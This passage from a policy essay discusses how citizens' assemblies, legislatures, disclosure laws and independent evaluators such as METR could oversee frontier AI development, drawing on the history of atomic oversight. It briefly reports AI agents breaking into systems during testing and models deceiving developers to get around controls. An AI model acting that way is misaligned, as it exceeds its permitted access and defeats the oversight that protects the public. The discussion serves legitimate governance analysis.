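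The National Youth Council of Ireland held juries of young people, selected at random within categories such as age, disability and region. The juries supported keeping the moratorium on new data centres until there were stronger environmental safeguards, according to the council's *Irish Young People Decode AI* (2026). Ireland's energy regulator had replaced the policy that had worked as a moratorium before the council published this in June 2026.

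South Korea's new climate assembly has 200 members and a statutory basis. Climate Assembly Wiki's *AI and Data Centers*, an unofficial archive kept by a moderator, lists the subject as a proposed agenda item. The issues include whether to limit building around Seoul, where about 70% of the country's data centres are, and whether new ones must run entirely on renewable power from the start. Another is whether to regulate sites that train models differently from sites that run them, which is closer to frontier development than anything the other organisers asked about.

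The Brussels region is holding an assembly of about 65 residents on sustainable digital technology this autumn (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). It is part of a permanent series in which members of one round help choose the next round's subject.

| Trial | Influence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | Consulted | EU institutions owed the panel no reply |
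| Taiwan, 2024 | Consulted | The ministry used the results by choice |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Consulted | OpenAI kept control of its rules |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Consulted | Anthropic decided what to adopt |
| Switzerland, 2025 | Consulted | A university published the proposals to inform debate |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Consulted | The council promised a response, but not a written answer to each point |
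| Southern Highlands, 2026 | Consulted | The organisers have no power over planning |
| Irish youth juries, 2026 | Consulted | A youth organisation ran them |
| South Korea, 2026 | Consulted | Recommendations are advisory |
| Brussels, 2026 | Answered in writing | The regional government has undertaken to reply with reasons |

None of these consultations is binding, unlike Port Washington's referendum on tax relief. No organiser asked participants to decide how fast companies should develop frontier models, whether a particular training run should go ahead, or how much public money should go to compute. The Swiss members brought up research funding themselves but did not propose an amount.

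### Could an assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag and leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. By this reasoning, companies and governments would slow down if they could verify that their rivals had done so and had a witness they all trusted.

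The comparison works only if everyone prefers a shared slowdown to being ahead. A government that would rather win the race will keep going even if it trusts its rivals completely, and President Trump has already refused to slow down. An assembly would also need inspectors to tell it what was happening inside the data centres.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a more modest role for a national assembly, whose members could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and could later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Under a law like the proposed FRONTIER Act, for example, they could advise on what should count as grounds for suspending a model's development.

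### Small groups, sponsors and unanswered reports

Even a perfect random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points in a poll. Supporters reply that an assembly's job is to produce proposals that informed people can accept, and that a poll can later measure support for those proposals. Organisers can also test the results on a larger group. In a 2026 trial about housing in Sydney, RadicalxChange and its partner Amplify first worked with 22 residents already active in planning disputes, then checked the conclusions with 150 people recruited to reflect the same neighbourhoods.

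The sponsor's influence over the agenda is a more serious problem. The Swiss assembly asked for long-term research funding and named EPFL, the university that organised the assembly, among the possible recipients. An EPFL professor had given the introductory talk, which covered Swiss AI projects. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have made the same recommendation without the talk, but a separate organiser would have removed the doubt. In Australia, Heilbuth called the need for data centres "largely a settled question". Senator Pocock, who wants to pause approvals, would dispute that.

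Companies have even more control over their own consultations. Landemore suggests starting a worldwide consultation through commercial chatbots, because only the companies that run them can reach a billion people quickly. She accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy and that the models might distort people's views when summarising them. A sponsor would have less influence over an assembly if members could add questions and choose some witnesses, but this would not help if the sponsor controlled the summary.

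Sponsors can also do nothing. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and had to repeat the request in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet Ireland also has the best evidence that advisory assemblies can influence decisions. A citizens' assembly there recommended legalising abortion in 2017, a parliamentary committee examined its report, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum the next year. Making an assembly's decisions binding would be harder to defend, since voters cannot remove members chosen by lot.

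### The power to challenge a decision

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that early input is not enough if people cannot challenge what a company does later. They worry that a company can leave contentious subjects out of an assembly and treat agreement among the participants as public consent, though they do not reject assemblies altogether. Leaders who expect to be challenged have a continuing reason to respond, and people whom the organisers left out can still object.

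They name three conditions for this: people can organise, several bodies are independent enough to check one another, and challengers have information that does not come only from the company. One of their examples is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Complaints, press reports, class actions, Senate inquiries and a royal commission together exposed it.

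The argument is persuasive for decisions about compute because officials usually approve a site before anyone knows which models it will train. One of Cohen and Suzor's suggestions, letting public-interest groups enforce terms in court if the government does not, would also suit a public compute contract.

But a challenge needs a rule to enforce, as they acknowledge, and no law limits most private training runs. Well-funded groups are also better at organising than the people invited to an assembly by letter. Early deliberation can help write the rules that people can later enforce through a right of challenge.

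### Tying an assembly to a budget vote

Melbourne offers a precedent from outside AI. In 2014 the city asked a panel of 43 people, selected largely at random, to advise on its ten-year financial plan, worth about A$5 billion. The panel could question officials and examine the city's finances, and the council adopted most of its recommendations. In 2020 the state of Victoria passed a law requiring all its councils to use "deliberative engagement" when they prepare such plans. Councils need not choose participants at random, and councillors keep the final vote.

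A national parliament could adapt this for public compute. Suppose it planned to spend 2 billion over five years, about what Britain intends to invest by 2030. A statute could set out the following procedure:

1. Parliament releases 400 million at once, so that work can start, and sets a date a year later for a vote on the rest.
2. The national audit office, rather than the ministry or a supplier, draws 100 people by lot and appoints the facilitators.
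3. The assembly considers whether to spend the remaining 1.6 billion, who should get computing time, and what suppliers must disclose. It may recommend spending nothing, and members may add questions.
4. The minister publishes a reply to every recommendation at least four weeks before the vote.
5. Parliament votes first on the assembly's version of the budget and then on any amendments.
6. If the minister has not replied, anyone may ask a court to block the second payment until the reply appears.

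This would rank as "answered in writing" on the scale. Parliament could still reject everything the assembly proposed, but only in a recorded vote, after members had seen the minister's reasons. The EU's gigafactories would suit the procedure well, because most of the public money already depends on later budgets. Suppliers would dislike the uncertainty and might charge more for the first stage.

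A legislature could use the same steps before approving a loan guarantee or a tax break for data centres. A company that builds with its own money would not need that approval, so an assembly could influence it only by advising on the permits and safety rules that apply to everyone.

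## Can a legislature oversee work that must be kept secret?

A parliament can attach conditions only to work it knows about, and frontier developers have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. A thief could use a description of how a company protects its model weights, and a less careful rival could use its training methods. The atomic bomb was an extreme case of this problem, because most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing about it. After the war, Congress created a committee with a legal right to know everything about the atomic program.

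### How Congress paid for the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress voted for the money, but most members thought it was for something else.

Patterson (1945), the under-secretary of war, explained in a memo how the army funded the project. It took the money from funds for its Corps of Engineers and from a budget line called "Expediting Production". When it needed more, officials met a House subcommittee in secret, mentioned the project "in a general way", and said it was why the sums under those headings were so large.

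In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for the atomic bomb, but only eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. According to the National Constitution Center, Harry Truman, then a senator, asked about the unexplained costs, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop his investigation. Truman learned the details in April 1945, after becoming president.

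The votes made the spending lawful but gave Congress almost no control over it. The secrecy was also imperfect. Patterson noted that members had heard a good deal from their constituents, and Aftergood (2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations of leaks. Aftergood thinks later secret programmes followed the project's example by hiding their budgets and telling Congress very little. A government today could still hide the purpose of a site as large as New Carlisle, though not the site itself.

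### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of atomic energy. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee had exclusive jurisdiction over all atomic bills, civilian and military. It was also the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to legislate.

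According to Power Magazine, Congress expanded the powers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1951, letting it nullify actions proposed by the Atomic Energy Commission, the White House or the armed forces. The committee later wrote the yearly bills that authorised the commission's budget. It also had its own staff. The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* lists former provisions on classifying the committee's information and keeping records of everything it did.

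This access mattered in a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building the reactor, although the commission's own safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence to call it safe. The commission did not publish the advisers' report, but one commissioner told the Joint Committee about their doubts. The following year Congress required the advisers to report publicly and the commission to hold hearings on reactor licences.

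The same 1957 law helps to explain why critics called the committee a promoter of the industry. The law, still known by the names of committee members Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, limited victims' claims from a reactor accident to about $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. A study for the commission that year estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so victims might have recovered 8% of their losses.

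Members had also pressed the commission to build reactors faster than it wanted to, and several came from states with large nuclear sites. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* credits the committee with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. Encouraging those uses was a legitimate aim, but it gave members a reason to play down the risks. Other legislators could not easily challenge them because the committee decided which secret testimony to reveal. According to Power Magazine, the commission used the committee as protection against the White House.

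By the 1970s opposition to nuclear power was growing, and other committees wanted some of the Joint Committee's jurisdiction. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission so that one agency would no longer both promote and license reactors. The Joint Committee lost the agency it had been set up to oversee, and some of its most powerful members retired. The House took away the committee's power over bills in January 1977. That September, Congress abolished the committee and reassigned its functions, but the law kept a section on giving information to congressional committees (U.S. Congress, 1977).

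The committee had real control because it learned about plans early, had staff who understood them, and could refuse to fund them. A right to information alone would have achieved much less. Exclusive jurisdiction added to its power but did the most damage, because no other committee could correct it. An AI committee could have early notice, knowledgeable staff, and the power to refuse funding while other committees kept the right to examine the same subject. It could not have the 1951 veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. It could still require notice and a waiting period, which would give Congress time to pass such a law.

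### Would a single project be easier to oversee?

Some people want governments to bring frontier development into one central project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Congress would create and fund it, but also give officials broad authority to sign multiyear contracts. Legislators would therefore make the largest decision at the start and have less power over the budget afterwards.

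In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot project, increase investment according to the results, and then absorb the remaining projects. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that countries enforced their AI rules. Countries that did not take part could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and secure than one run by a technology company or a single state, but that building these institutions could take decades.

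The third model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded by treaty in 1954. Each member state has one vote on its council and pays according to its national income. When the European Commission announced the gigafactories, it compared them to CERN, although private consortia will run them. The comparison is weakest on secrecy, because CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A frontier laboratory that published everything would give away its weights. Money is another obstacle, since New Carlisle has already cost more than 20 years of CERN's budget.

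None of these projects exists. The table follows the proposals where they are specific, and otherwise shows what existing law or CERN's example would suggest.

| Project | Who would authorise it | Who would pay | Who would inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National programme | Congress, by statute | Federal government | Congressional committees and auditors |
| Allied partnership | Participating governments, with parliaments approving their shares | Governments and companies | National regulators and an international agency |
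| Laboratory like CERN | Parliaments that ratify a treaty | Member states, by national income | A council of member states and its auditors |

The main objection to all three is that one project would remove rival centres of power. Rivals help outsiders find out what is going wrong. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of its agents' break-ins led Anthropic to search its own test records. Researchers who object to one company's plans can also leave for another. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", had also worked at OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Critics inside a single project would have nowhere comparable to go. A government that owned the project would also be regulating itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

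Supporters can reply that rivalry is why no company feels able to slow down alone. A single project would not have to worry about domestic competitors, though it might still race against China. Belfield's stages suggest a compromise in which legislatures approve the pilot but require a separate vote before it absorbs anyone else. Legislatures could then judge how well they had overseen the pilot while independent laboratories still existed for comparison.

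### What private laboratories have to disclose

For now, private companies develop frontier AI, and a few laws require them to disclose information about that work. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois details come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | What developers must disclose | To whom | How fast |
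|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework | The public | At least yearly review |
| | Critical safety incidents | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency office | Normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | The public | Before the law's duties apply |
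| | Critical safety incidents | State government | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Evidence for an audit | Independent auditor | Yearly, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Models above a compute threshold | European Commission | Two weeks |
| | Serious incidents | European Commission | Without undue delay |
| | Technical documents | European Commission | On request |

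A short reporting deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. California's definition mostly requires a death or an injury, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into a government website and exposes data. The state does require reports of some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

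California's quarterly summaries are unusual because they cover what companies do with models before release, but the public cannot obtain them under the state's public-records law. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years. The emergency office may send incident reports to the state legislature but does not have to. So whether a legislator sees information that a company had to disclose may depend on an official's decision.

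Unlike the other states, Illinois will have an auditor look at the company's evidence as well as the company's description of it. But Just Security notes that neither California nor New York lets regulators stop a model's deployment. Federal preemption could also limit new state duties.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even if training has not finished. The New Carlisle data centre could pass that threshold in less than two hours at full theoretical speed.

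It is less clear whether these powers cover accidents during internal tests. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption excludes them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The question may soon matter, because on December 4 Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

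British MPs are still trying to establish which reporting requirements apply to incidents like the OpenAI break-ins. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers what those requirements were and whether they were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on computing power, benchmarks and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

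METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Readers could check part of this against public results, since the same method gave 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer.

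In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which left readers unable to check it. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but even describing some of the redactions risked revealing the information they concealed. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

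The redacted material matters for policy as well as for verification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A legislature would want to see that analysis when deciding how urgently to act.

The public still learned something from the review that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above two was plausible (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Evaluators who had read the private version agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that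 the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

METR has also criticised Anthropic when METR had less access. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. So the access does not seem to have made METR uncritical, though it can criticise only what Anthropic lets it see.

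Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The new terms give Anthropic no veto, limit redactions to narrow categories, and let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). For the November assessment, however, Anthropic could redact anything not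 already public.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, whose Commons committee is investigating AI safety, gave Anthropic a week to supply METR's full safety report or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic refused. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

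Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it worries that other developers will learn from the evidence. That is a reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that promises confidentiality. The company may fear a leak, with some reason. In 2018 the Commons culture committee obtained internal Facebook documents from a businessman visiting London and published many of them, although a Californian court had sealed them.

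### Committees, inspectors and a date for publication

A committee with security clearance would address part of that fear. Its members and staff would pass security checks, read the evidence in a secure room and face penalties for disclosing it. Britain and the United States already have such committees for intelligence agencies. Unlike a British committee, Congress can also subpoena an American company, and Mowshowitz thinks it should subpoena Anthropic.

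Clearance does not give members the expertise to judge what they read. After a secret briefing on a surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president that he could not properly evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff. A committee that saw METR's evidence would need technical staff with the same clearance, as the Joint Committee had. It should also be able to tell other legislators whether the secret evidence supports the public conclusion, even if it cannot tell them why.

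Independent inspectors could see far more than a committee. Anthropic has compared METR's new role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners are public officials with legal powers, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. An Australian committee has proposed placing experts inside AI companies. A legislature could give such inspectors a right of entry, public funding and permission to report to the legislature without the company's approval. Finding enough inspectors would be difficult because the AI companies want to hire the same people. According to its home page, METR already gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so some of the expertise can serve public authorities as well.

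Delayed publication would let everyone else check the inspectors and the committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read the full record of each important decision while the public gets a summary. The company could withhold material only for a stated reason and period, and could never hide that the record exists. American law already requires delayed publication from the Federal Reserve, which must release the details of certain loans to banks about two years after making them, when the news can no longer start a run on a bank.

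At the pace METR estimates, Anthropic would make as much progress during a two-year publication delay as it previously made in about four years. Delayed publication therefore cannot replace a committee that reads the evidence immediately. But members would have more reason to ask difficult questions if they knew that voters would read the file in two years. The Joint Committee, by contrast, could keep its secret testimony closed for as long as it liked.
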